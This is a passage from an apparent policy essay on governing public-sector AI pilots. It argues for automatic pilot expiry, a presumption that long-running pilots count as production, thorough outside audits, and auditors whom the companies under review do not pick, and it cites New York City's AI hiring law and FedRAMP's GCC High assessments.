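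The best protection against neglect is for a pilot to end automatically unless someone renews it, as under the EU's limit on real-world testing. A team may try to restart the same pilot under a new name, so the limit should apply to the function rather than the project. The threat to stop must also be credible. By the time FedRAMP decided on GCC High, several agencies depended on it, and an expiry date alone would not have given them an alternative.

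Under a presumption of production, a system counts as production once it passes its end date or crosses a threshold, unless its owner shows otherwise. The EU similarly presumes that general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations pose systemic risk, but lets a developer argue that a particular model does not. A presumption suits varied cases, and an owner gains nothing from missing records. However, it works only if someone independent judges the owner's argument. Under M-25-21, a department can reject the presumption of high impact by itself.

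Outside audits can catch wrong labels that everyone inside an organization has an interest in leaving alone, but only if the audits are thorough. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to AI Audits USA, the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. Auditors should also sample systems that their owners consider exempt, since checking only registered systems would miss the most important mistakes.

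An auditor would have less reason to keep doubts out of the official report if the government paid it, or if the company paid it but could not choose it. Microsoft hired and paid the firms that assessed GCC High, as FedRAMP's rules allow. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two of these firms had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine.

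The designs work better together. The benefits office could offer appeals from the first day and increase its monitoring as more teams joined. After three months the tool would count as production unless the manager persuaded someone outside the project otherwise, and an auditor would check a random sample of those decisions each year. This would require little of the office during a short trial, but if the office still called the tool a pilot in the eighth month, it would already have had to explain why.
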